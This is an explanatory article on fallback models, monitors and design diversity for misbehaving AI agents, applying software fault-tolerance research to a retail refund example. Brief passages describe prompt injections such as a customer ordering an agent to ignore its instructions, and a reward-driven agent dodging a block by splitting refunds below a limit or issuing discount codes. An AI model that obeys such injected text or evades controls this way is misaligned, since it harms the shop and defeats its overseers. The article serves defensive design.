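# Design diversity and fallback models for misbehaving AI systems

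## What it means to replace a misbehaving AI system with another

A fallback arrangement keeps a service going, or stops it safely, when the AI system that normally provides it misbehaves. It has three parts. The main system is the AI model or controller that does the work. A monitor watches the main system's inputs, outputs or actions and decides whether to set it aside. The fallback is whatever then takes over: another model, an earlier version of the same one, a program of fixed rules, a person, or a safe stop. The case for a fallback arrangement depends mostly on design diversity, which means building two or more systems for the same job separately so that they do not share design faults.

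The vocabulary comes from the engineering of dependable computers, a field decades older than today's language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes failures, errors and faults, terms that are often used interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is whatever investigators judge to have caused the error, and it can lie dormant until some input activates it. If an AI agent pays the wrong account, the payment is the failure, the wrong account number in its working notes is the error, and the fault is whatever in its training or instructions put the number there.

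### A refund, from flag to replacement

*LedgerAgent* (2026), a paper on keeping agents (language models that can call software tools) to company policy, describes a case from a set of simulated retail tasks. A customer of an online shop asks to return a $989.70 tablet and get the refund on a credit card. The agent looks up the orders and offers to refund a Mastercard, and the customer agrees. But the customer paid with a gift card, and shop policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile. The agent had retrieved the payment method with the order before it offered the forbidden refund.

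The monitor here is a policy gate, a layer of software that checks each proposed change against the records before it takes effect. It stops the refund and returns the reason to the same model, which can try again. In a fallback arrangement, the monitor would block the refund, cut off the agent's access to the refund tool, and pass the order record, the customer's request and the reason for the block to the fallback. The fallback might be another company's model, a short program that can refund only the original payment method, or an employee. The customer would then get an offer of $989.70 on the gift card.

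### Why a second copy is not enough

The cheapest fallback is a second copy of the main system. This is often a sound choice for hardware, and engineers have protected computers against physical faults since the 1940s. Parts wear out or break at different times, so when one fails, its copy can probably keep working. Software faults are design mistakes rather than wear, and Avizienis (1990) points out in *Software Fault Tolerance* that copying a program also copies its mistakes.

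The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its backup unit had the same software fault as the unit it was meant to replace. The rocket carried two units for measuring its attitude and movement, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the software tried to convert a number into a 16-bit format too small to hold it. Engineers had taken the code almost unchanged from Ariane 4, which built up much less horizontal speed early in flight. The standby unit shut itself down first, and the active unit did the same one data cycle (72 milliseconds) later, so the flight computer had no working unit to switch to. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Board blamed the Ariane programme's culture of planning only for random hardware failures.

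The remedy is older than electronic computers. In 1834, when computers were people who did calculations, Dionysius Lardner recommended giving the same calculation to separate computers, preferably using different methods. Research on applying the idea to software began in the 1970s, under Brian Randell at Newcastle and Avizienis at the University of California, Los Angeles.

### Four arrangements

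The Los Angeles group developed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from one specification, all the programs run on every input, and a decision rule looks for a result on which they agree. The specification must state exactly what the programs should do without dictating how. The teams must also be isolated so that one team's misunderstanding does not spread, and there must be a rule for how far two answers can differ and still count as the same. With only two versions, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which version to trust. If a majority of the versions make the same mistake, the decision rule accepts it. Voting would not work for the wording of a reply, but on the refund desk three models could each propose an order number, an amount and a destination, and the payment system would act only where two match.

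The Newcastle group's recovery block runs one program at a time. Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, sets out the steps:

1. The main program runs, and an acceptance test checks its result.
2. If the result fails, the computer restores the state it was in before the program started.
3. An alternate program runs from that state and faces the same test.
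4. If every alternate fails, the whole block counts as failed, and recovery moves up to the block that encloses it.

The test is the weak point. In one of Melliar-Smith's examples, the test for a sorting program checks that the items are in order and that their sum has not changed. A faulty program that turned a 3 and a 5 into two 4s would pass. Even if the alternates and the test fail independently, as his probability analysis assumes, having more than two alternates does not change the approximate rate of undetected errors, which still depends on the chance that the test misses an error. The system must also be able to restore its earlier state, which it cannot do once money has left the shop's account, so a refund desk has to test a proposed refund before paying it.

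Control engineers use the term simplex architecture for a design in which a monitor switches to a simple safe controller. The two systems don't have to do the same thing. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, ask only that both meet the same set of requirements. Their example is the oxygen mask in an airliner, which is a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin but enough to keep the passengers alive. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the technique as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. The technique needs a written definition of the states to avoid, a controller simple enough for engineers to check, and a switch that acts while recovery is still possible. For refunds, the controller could be a few dozen lines of code that repay the original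 payment method up to a fixed sum and send everything else to a person.

The last arrangement is to go back to an earlier version of the model. Melliar-Smith noted that old releases are a plentiful source of alternates, and NASA staff had suggested keeping a simple, heavily validated flight-control program permanently in reserve while improved releases ran as the primary. An operator of an AI model needs a working copy of the old version, the instructions and tools it used, and a record of how it behaved. The operator also needs some reason to think that the fault was introduced later, which is often the hardest requirement to meet. Successive versions tend to share training data and methods, so the old version may have the same fault.

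### Why the cause matters

Whether any of these replacements helps depends on why the main system went wrong. The causes fall roughly into four types: an occasional error, a systematic flaw from training, a hostile input, and an unwanted goal.

Almost any replacement fixes an occasional error, even a second try by the same model. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so an agent may read a payment record correctly ninety-nine times and misread it once. Running identical copies of ordinary software can also protect against design faults, but the benefit varies widely. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, cite records of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The pairs survived 82% of the failures that software caused, because many of these arise only in a temporary state that the two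 machines did not share. When two researchers retried failed inputs with small changes, on programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment with independently written software, the retry failed between 0 and 99% of the time, depending on the fault.

A systematic flaw is one that training has built in. A model that has learned to send refunds to whichever card a customer mentions will do so on every such order, and so will its copies, so only a replacement without that flaw helps. Melliar-Smith's formulas show how much the benefit of an alternate depends on the mix of random and shared errors. Let $f$ be the rate of random coding errors, $F$ the rate of design errors that affect every alternate and the test alike, and $g$ the chance that the test misses a random error. For a single recovery block, the rate of undetected errors falls from $f + F$ to about $gf + F$. With invented figures of $g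 = 0.1$, $f = 10$ and $F = 1$ per 10,000 runs, the rate falls from 11 to 2. If the values of $f$ and $F$ are swapped, it falls only from 11 to 10.1. Melliar-Smith expected thoroughly tested flight software to be closer to the second case, because testing removes the random errors and leaves the shared ones.

Sometimes the flaw is outside the model. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that store memories of past cases, includes an agent that remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels and extends the practice to parcels the customer signed for. A new model given the same memory may make the same mistake. In a task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the flaw is in the operator's instructions, which tell the agent never to admit that the shop has denied a refund and to say that the request is with the finance department, although nobody has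 sent it there. A fallback model that follows instructions more closely would mislead the customer more consistently.

Hostile inputs are messages written to make the system misbehave. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives the example of a customer who orders the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. The Era benchmark has a subtler one, in which a support ticket contains a customer's comment that staff have already approved the full refund. The main system may work well for every other customer. Replacing it helps only if the fallback resists the same text or never sees it. A language model that receives the whole ticket is exposed to the same attack, but a rule-based program that reads only the payment record is immune to it.

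Models also mistake legitimate instructions for attacks. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a run in which a support agent treated its operator's instructions as an attack and skipped the sales script they required before a refund. The agent correctly passed an $899 refund, above its $500 limit, to billing staff, so a monitor that checked only amounts would have missed the error.

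An unwanted goal is the hardest cause to deal with. For example, if training rewarded the refund agent for customer ratings, it might learn to buy good ratings with the shop's money. If the operator blocks one refund, the agent may issue a discount code or split the sum into payments below the limit, so the operator has to remove the agent's access, not just block the one action. A fallback trained on the same reward may have the same goal, and any notes the agent writes for its successor are suspect. Real cases are hard to classify. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over 700 AI agents that allegedly attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Even if the allegation is true, the conduct alone would not show whether the agents had an unwanted goal or pursued an assigned one by unacceptable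 means.

### Four conditions for success

A switch works only if the monitor fires, it fires in time, the fallback does not share the fault, and the fallback does the job well enough. The chance of success is the product of four probabilities, each assuming the earlier requirements have been met. Even if each probability is 0.9, the product is about 0.66, so the switch fails in about a third of cases.

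The monitor can flag only what its designers thought to look for. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, defines a violation in a way that is usable for refunds. An agent commits a violation if it takes an irreversible step without making a disclosure the policy requires, or without a clear sign that the customer wanted that specific action. The gift-card case would pass the consent check because the customer agreed, so the shop needs a separate check on where the refund goes.

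When the checks run is partly a software setting. By default, OpenAI's toolkit for agents runs its checks alongside the main agent and interrupts it if a check finds a problem. This saves time but lets the agent start work before the checks finish. OpenAI's developer documentation recommends making the agent wait when starting it is too expensive or risky. The toolkit can also hold a sensitive action until a person approves it. An agent should clearly wait before making a payment that can't be reversed.

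Littlewood and colleagues ask of every kind of defensive software, from a full second version to a small monitor, how likely it is to fail when the main program fails. An operator cannot tell this from the fallback's overall error rate, because a fallback that is wrong on 1% of all orders may be wrong on most of the orders the main system gets wrong.

A fallback also has to do the job well enough. A program that refuses every refund never pays the wrong account, but it fails every customer who is owed one. People are a good fallback only if customers can reach them. From 1 January 2027, a California law will require companies with revenue above $500 million to connect a customer to a member of staff, or arrange a return call, within 15 minutes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A shop whose monitor sends a tenth of its conversations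 to staff needs enough staff to handle them.

### Containing a fault and repairing it

Even a successful switch to a fallback system leaves the fault in the main system. Avizienis and colleagues distinguish fault tolerance, in which the system itself isolates a fault, from maintenance, in which an outside agent such as a repairman removes it. For an AI model, maintenance means that someone retrains it, corrects its instructions or cleans its memory. If the model returns to work before then, it may fail in the same way on the next similar request.

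Melliar-Smith adds that repairing the damage is another separate job. Replacing a faulty program does not correct the database entries it corrupted. The refund desk would have to find the earlier refunds that went to the wrong cards, and it can do that only if the monitor and the payment system keep records.

A service can run for a long time on containment alone, which is dangerous. Avizienis and colleagues warn that compensating smoothly for faults can conceal a gradual loss of the redundancy that makes the compensation possible. If the fallback quietly handles every gift-card return for six months, it has become the shop's main system for gift-card returns, and it has no fallback of its own.

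## Why separately built systems fail together more often than chance predicts

Suppose a refund desk buys its main system and its fallback from different companies, and each gets 1% of orders wrong. If their failures were independent, meaning that one system's failure on an order did not change the other's chance of failing on it, both would be wrong on 1% of 1% of orders, or one in 10,000. Engineers make this calculation for hardware parts that wear out separately. For separately written programs, it nearly always underestimates how often both fail, even if the two teams never communicate.

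In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved that separately built programs fail together more often than chance predicts because some inputs are harder to handle than others. If one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) give the example of flight-control software, for which landing in turbulent wind shear is harder than level flight in calm air.

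### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee imagine the population of all the programs that developers might write to a given specification. Building a version amounts to drawing one program from this population at random. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of the population that fails on $x$. Later authors call $\theta$ the difficulty function. Inputs also arrive at random, each with a fixed probability, and $E$ stands for the average over them. The result takes four steps:

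1. A randomly drawn version fails on a random input with probability $E[\theta]$.
2. On one particular input $x$, two versions drawn separately each fail with probability $\theta(x)$. Neither draw affects the other, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$.
3. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is $E[\theta^2]$.
4. The variance of $\theta$ is by definition $E[\theta^2] - (E[\theta])^2$, so

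$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. Making failures rarer doesn't make them independent, because independence depends on how evenly they fall across the inputs.

Step 2 assumes the best case for design diversity, in which the teams are perfectly isolated and their versions fail independently on any given input. Their failures are still dependent overall because we don't know which input will arrive next.

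In the refund example, suppose 10% of orders are hard, and each version fails on a hard order with probability 0.1 and never on the rest. Each version then fails on 1% of orders. Two versions both fail on $0.1 \times 0.1^2$, or 0.1% of orders, which is ten times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. With three versions and a majority vote, the vote fails on a hard order with probability $3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028$. It therefore fails on 0.28% of all orders, compared with about 0.03% if failures were independent.

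The most useful figure for judging a fallback is the shared-failure rate, the share of the main system's failures on which the fallback also fails. If the main system fails on 100 of 10,000 orders and the fallback fails on 10 of those 100, the rate is 10%. If the two systems failed independently, it would equal the fallback's failure rate across all orders, which is 1% in this example. The fallback is still well worth having because it gets the other 90 orders right.

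The outcome depends heavily on how concentrated the difficulty is. Each version in the following table fails on 1% of orders overall.

| Share of orders that are hard | Chance that a version fails on a hard order | Two versions both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| 2% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1.25% | 0.8 | 0.8% | 1.12% |
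| 1% | 1 | 1% | 1% |

A second version helps in every row but the last, but voting stops helping sooner. When more than half the population of versions fails on an input, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single version, and adding voters makes it worse. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a case in which seven versions do better than any larger number. Even mild differences in difficulty between inputs increase the number of versions needed to meet a strict target. In another of their hypothetical cases, no more than a tenth of the population fails on any input, and the average version fails on 0.02% of inputs. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if versions failed independently.

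The same algebra covers retries of a single language model, with $\theta(x)$ as the chance that one attempt fails on $x$. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this on numerical estimates. For a given question, the errors of repeated attempts were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032. Across questions, the median correlation was 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the data set. Most of the error therefore depended on the question rather than chance, so a retry would largely repeat it.

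These results are averages over all the pairs that developers might have built, but a particular pair may share every failure or none. For two known systems, Littlewood and colleagues write the probability that both fail as $P_A P_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\omega_A, \omega_B)$, where $\omega_A$ is 1 on inputs where system A fails and 0 elsewhere, and $\omega_B$ is the same for B. The covariance can have either sign, and a description of how the two teams worked is not enough to determine it.

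### Two development methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing techniques. Each method has its own population of possible programs and so its own difficulty function, $\theta_A$ or $\theta_B$. On a given input, one version from each method both fail with probability $\theta_A(x)\theta_B(x)$. Averaging over inputs gives

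$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A \theta_B] = E[\theta_A]E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

A covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, a pair of systems fails together less often than it would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that method A has trouble with split payments and method B with foreign currencies. Each group makes up 10% of orders, no order is in both, and a version fails on its own method's hard orders with probability 0.1. Each version still fails on 1% of orders, but the two never fail together. The covariance is −0.0001, which exactly cancels the 0.01% joint failure rate that independence predicts. A small overlap between the groups removes this advantage. If 1% of all orders are in both groups, the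 joint failure rate returns to 0.01%, and if 5% are, it rises to 0.05%. The two methods must share less than a tenth of their hard orders for the versions to fail together less often than independence predicts.

Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. A weaker result holds without that assumption, because $(\theta_A - \theta_B)^2$ is never negative and so $E[\theta_A\theta_B]$ is at most the average of $E[\theta_A^2]$ and $E[\theta_B^2]$. A mixed pair is therefore no worse than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair. If those two pairs are equally good, the mixed pair is at least as good as either.

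If B is the weaker method, an AB pair can fail more often than an AA pair. Suppose B's versions fail with probability 0.5 on foreign-currency orders and 0.2 on split payments. A and B fail most often on different kinds of orders, but an AB pair still fails on 0.2% of orders, twice as many as an AA pair.

Voting has no comparable guarantee. Littlewood and colleagues note that three equally reliable methods can produce a worse two-out-of-three system than one method used three times. Suppose gift-card, split-payment and foreign-currency orders each make up 0.5% of all orders. Versions built with method A always fail on gift-card and split-payment orders, those built with B on split-payment and foreign-currency orders, and those built with C on gift-card and foreign-currency orders. Three versions from any one method fail together on 1% of orders. With one version from each method, two of the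 three fail on every order of these kinds, so the vote fails on 1.5%. The same diversity helps when one version is the main system and another is its fallback, because versions from A and B both fail only on split-payment orders, which are 0.5% of the total.

### What forced diversity has to change

Forced diversity means requiring teams to work differently instead of leaving the differences to chance. It reduces coincident failures (failures of two or more systems on the same input) only if it changes which inputs are likely to cause failures. For example, requiring a second programming language helps only if that language prevents mistakes on inputs where versions written in the first language fail.

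On the refund desk, a second language model that reads the same tickets as the first may be error-prone on the same orders. A fixed-rule program that reads only the payment record is error-prone on orders its programmers forgot to write a rule for. The program may well make more errors overall and still be the better fallback, as long as its errors are on orders the first model handles correctly.

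Littlewood and colleagues explain that software managers can rarely plan this because they seldom know the strengths and weaknesses of each method. Their knowledge is usually about how often people make a mistake rather than how often that mistake causes a failure in use. An operator of AI models is better placed, because it can run two finished candidates on thousands of past orders and see where each one fails.

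### Three measures and what they miss

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested independence with a z-statistic. Let $n$ be the number of tests and $K$ the number on which two or more versions failed. From each version's own failure rate, they calculated $P_{\text{more}}$, the probability that two or more would fail on the same test if failures were independent. Then

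$$z = \frac{K - nP_{\text{more}}}{\sqrt{nP_{\text{more}}(1 - P_{\text{more}})}}.$$

A value of $z$ above 2.33 rejects independence at the 99% level. The statistic measures the strength of the evidence for dependence and is a poor measure of the amount of dependence. With the same systems and a hundred times as many tests, $z$ is about ten times as large. It also counts a test that eight versions fail the same as a test that two versions fail.

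The φ coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two records of failure, each scored 1 for a failure and 0 for a success:

$$\varphi = \frac{P_{AB} - P_A P_B}{\sqrt{P_A(1-P_A)P_B(1-P_B)}},$$

where $P_{AB}$ is the share of tests on which both fail. It does not grow with the number of tests. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, use a z-statistic for pairs of programs that is equal to φ times $\sqrt{T-1}$, where $T$ is the number of tests. The weakness of φ is that it can reach 1 only if both systems fail equally often.

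The excess ratio divides the observed number of coincident failures by the number that independence predicts. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) reran Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They counted 429 coincident failures against a predicted 115.36, a ratio of 3.7. The ratio is unstable when failures are rare. If independence predicts 0.1 coincident failures in a test, the ratio is 10 if one occurs and 0 if none do.

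Three versions of the refund desk show how much the measures can differ. The first two rows come from the worked example with one method. In the last row, the fallback fails on 10% of orders, including every order the main system gets wrong.

| Case | z | φ | Excess ratio | Shared-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail on 1%; 10,000 orders | 9 | 0.09 | 10 | 10% |
| Both fail on 1%; 1,000,000 orders | 90 | 0.09 | 10 | 10% |
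| Main system fails on 1%, fallback on 10%; 10,000 orders | 28 | 0.30 | 10 | 100% |

The fallback in the last row is useless, yet its φ looks moderate and its excess ratio is the same as before. The shared-failure rate equals the excess ratio multiplied by the fallback's own failure rate, so an operator can do little with a published ratio without also knowing the fallback's failure rate.

All three measures count two wrong answers as a coincident failure whether or not the answers match. This is right for a fallback, because the customer gets a wrong answer either way. But whether the answers match matters a good deal for a vote or a comparison, because two models that pick different wrong cards visibly disagree. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts only matching wrong answers and corrects for how tempting each question's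 wrong options are.

The measures also don't account for some inputs being harder than others. Knight and Leveson's calculation assumes that a version is equally likely to fail on every test, which Eckhardt and Lee had shown to be implausible even for perfectly isolated teams. A high $z$ therefore can't show whether the programmers had the same misconception or just found the same inputs hard. For this reason, Nogueira and colleagues analyse ordinary tests and edge cases separately.

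In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) went further and added each question's difficulty to the baseline. In data that included 72 language models' answers to 14,042 questions, much of the apparent excess correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' answers. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, shared errors made questions look hard, and the correlation shrank to noise. It returned as they added other companies' models. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of joint failure.

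An operator deciding whether to install a fallback should use the uncorrected shared-failure rate, because it describes what will happen to customers. The corrected figures are more useful for deciding what to try next. If the same orders are hard for nearly every model, changing supplier will achieve little.

### Assumptions that AI models break

Eckhardt and Lee assume that each version is a separate random draw from the population. Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, calls this the independent sampling assumption and develops models without it, in which common influences affect both developments. AI models also need to be analyzed without this assumption. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting errors, suggests that models from different companies might err alike because of overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning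 on human feedback, and their shared transformer design. Operators also don't choose models at random. They prefer accurate ones, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong.

The closest theory for shared training data comes from work on shared tests. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, consider two versions that developers debug with the same randomly chosen set of tests. Let $\xi(x,t)$ be the chance that a version still fails on $x$ after debugging with test set $t$, and $\zeta(x)$ its average over all test sets. The probability that both versions fail on $x$ is then

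$$\zeta(x)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_t(\xi(x,t)).$$

The extra variance means the versions no longer fail independently even on a single known input, so step 2 of Eckhardt and Lee's proof does not hold. Popov and Littlewood suggest that the same formalism could describe any kind of commonality.

To apply it to training data, suppose that half of all the text collections that developers might have used contain a mistaken rule about refunds. Models trained on those collections fail on a hard order with probability 0.2, and the others never do. The average probability of failure on a hard order is still 0.1, and each model still fails on 1% of all orders. But if both models learned from the same collection, they fail together on a hard order with probability $0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.02$. They therefore fail together on 0.2% of all orders, twice the rate if each model's collection were drawn separately.

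A shared prompt can have the same effect. In the study of numerical estimates, the near-zero correlations held only after the calculations adjusted for differences between runs. Some models had received different versions of the prompt in different runs, and without that adjustment one model's errors correlated at up to 0.65 on a given question. An operator who gives the main system and the fallback the same instructions adds a common influence, regardless of who trained the models.

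AI developers also test on many of the same public benchmarks, which is close to the case Popov and Littlewood analysed. They found that if tests are hard to write but easy to run, running every test on both versions removes more faults than giving each version separate tests, and the pair improves even though its members become more alike.

They are more worried about testing two versions only by comparing their outputs. In the worst case, all coincident failures are identical, so the comparison never reveals them. If the refund desk's two models both fail in this way on 0.1% of orders, and engineers fix every error that a disagreement exposes, each model's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the pair still fails on 0.1%. The shared-failure rate has risen from 10% to 100%, so the fallback no longer adds anything.

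The models' other main assumption is that inputs arrive independently from a fixed distribution. Ordinary refund requests may come close to this from one month to the next, but attackers' requests do not, because someone who finds a message that works will send it again. The two methods whose hard orders never overlap would have had no coincident failures in tests on last year's orders. If attackers then found a wording that defeats each system half the time, independently of the other, and put it in 1% of tickets, both systems would fail together on 25 of every 10,000 orders.

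## What experiments with independently written programs found

Theory explains why separately written programs share failures, but finding out how many they share takes an experiment in which many people write the same program. Researchers have run such experiments since the 1970s, and in 2026 two groups ran similar ones with AI models as the programmers.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

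Knight and Leveson published the best-known experiment in 1986. Twenty-seven students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar echoes and checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then determines whether to launch an interceptor. The programming task came from an aerospace company. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification before giving it to the students because an earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in it.

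The students wrote their programs in Pascal and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each received 15 worked examples for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference program's.

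The 27 programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in a 2026 blog post, *Reliability via N-version programming?*. The z-statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 threshold for rejecting independence. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

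Someone choosing a fallback needs to know how often two programs fail on the same input. The published counts imply that an average pair failed together on 13 inputs in a million, while an average program failed on about 700. A second program picked at random would therefore have been right on about 98% of the inputs where the first one failed. If the programs had failed independently, that figure would have been more than 99.9%, but 98% is still a large benefit.

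The average hides enormous differences between pairs. In the table below, each pair has one program from each university.

| Main system | Fallback | Main system's failures | Fallback also failed | Shared-failure rate | Rate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 8 | Version 20 | 323 | 323 | 100% | 0.09% |
| Version 20 | Version 8 | 936 | 323 | 35% | 0.03% |
| Version 3 | Version 20 | 2,297 | 325 | 14% | 0.09% |
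| Version 22 | Version 3 | 9,656 | 52 | 0.5% | 0.23% |
| Version 24 | Version 3 | 260 | 0 | 0% | 0.23% |

Version 20 would have been useless as a fallback for version 8, because it failed on every input where version 8 failed. This was despite version 20 being right on 99.9% of all inputs and its author having studied at the other university. Using version 8 as the fallback for version 20 would have helped, because version 8 was right on 613 of the inputs where version 20 failed. Every program had passed the acceptance test, so the test results did not reveal any of this.

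### Different mistakes that cause the same failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Some of the others were careless mistakes. For example, one programmer typed the wrong array index, `y[i]` instead of `y[j]`, and the program failed 1,297 of the million tests.

The shared faults were subtler. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which is 180 degrees if that point is between the other two and zero if it is at one end. More than one programmer forgot one of these two cases. The omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another because the surrounding code differed, but the first program failed every time the second did.

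Programs with the same fault don't always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases with a computer's limited precision. This fault caused each of their programs to fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times.

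Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced each failure to its fault and found that apparently different logical errors could produce correlated failures. Some inputs are special cases that cause trouble in several parts of the solution, so programmers can go wrong on them in different ways. The difficulty function describes this effect. An operator who inspects two programs and finds no fault in common therefore can't rule out that they may fail on the same inputs. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor changes to the way programmers work would do little to reduce such failures.

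### The dispute over the method

Advocates of N-version programming, chiefly Avizienis and three of his former students, argued that a more disciplined process would have given a different result. Nearly five years after the first paper, Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the objections one by one.

Avizienis called the students' work a "casual programming process". Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier study at Avizienis's own university, though they conceded that the earlier study's 100 inputs may have been chosen for difficulty. Critics also asked whether the programmers were properly isolated, but some were 3,000 miles apart and had never met, and all the correlated failures involved programs from both universities. Experience didn't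 prevent shared failures either. One participant with more than ten years of professional scientific programming experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a student with no professional experience.

A stronger objection came from a later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults can't settle the matter, because different faults can cause coincident failures, and that the Los Angeles group had published no failure rates. They also pointed out that testing after acceptance found five more faults, two of them identical. These numbers are very small, but they fit a suspicion raised in the 1986 paper that ordinary testing removes the faults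 found in only one program and leaves those that several programs share.

The critics had a better case about what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson treated a vote as failed whenever most of the programs were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that the system produces a wrong result only if the wrong answers match. Knight and Leveson said that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Which view is right depends on whether the system can stop safely. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that can, because it turns the signals red when its two programs disagree, but an aircraft that needs a steering command while landing cannot.

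Knight and Leveson defended only the narrow conclusion that failures were not independent for this one problem. They acknowledged that they had not shown N-version programming to be useless, that their programs were small (at most about a thousand lines), and that students had written them. Later tests have all supported their narrow conclusion.

### One navigation program, built twice

NASA sponsored a larger experiment in 1985. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) describes 20 versions of an aerospace program that 60 programmers from four universities developed and certified. The program estimates a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors mounted on four faces of a solid, and must find and ignore any that have failed. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, the NASA group also rejected the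 hypothesis that the versions fail independently, and its members included John Kelly, who had criticised the 1986 experiment.

One group of errors shows how programmers can mishandle the same special case in different ways. The program compares the readings of neighbouring faces, which gives six comparisons. If one face is faulty, the three comparisons that involve it should fail. *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation* (Walker and Caglayan, 1991) found that three teams had assumed the converse, that three failed comparisons always have a face in common. Five teams, from three of the four universities, mishandled inputs on which four comparisons failed, but their code had little else in common. Two programs wrongly declared the whole system failed, a third did nothing, and a fourth went wrong on only 3 of the 15 possible combinations of four failed comparisons.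 In general, the teams had assumed that these situations would never occur.

Seventeen years later, 34 teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong wrote the same program in C, from a specification that the NASA project had since corrected. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) reports tests of these programs on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty programs never failed. The other four failed a total of 4,731 times, but only 57 inputs made two programs fail together, and none made three fail. All 57 involved one badly written program whose team had put intermediate results directly into the code to pass a particular test. The NASA programs had more than 21,000 coincident failures in about 921,000 tests.

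Some mistakes occurred in both experiments, despite the different country, decade and programming language. During development, 11 of the 20 NASA teams and 4 of the 34 Hong Kong teams forgot to cut the sensor inputs to 12 bits. Other mistakes from the NASA experiment did not recur. For example, no Hong Kong team divided by zero when every sensor failed, which Cai and colleagues attributed to better teaching.

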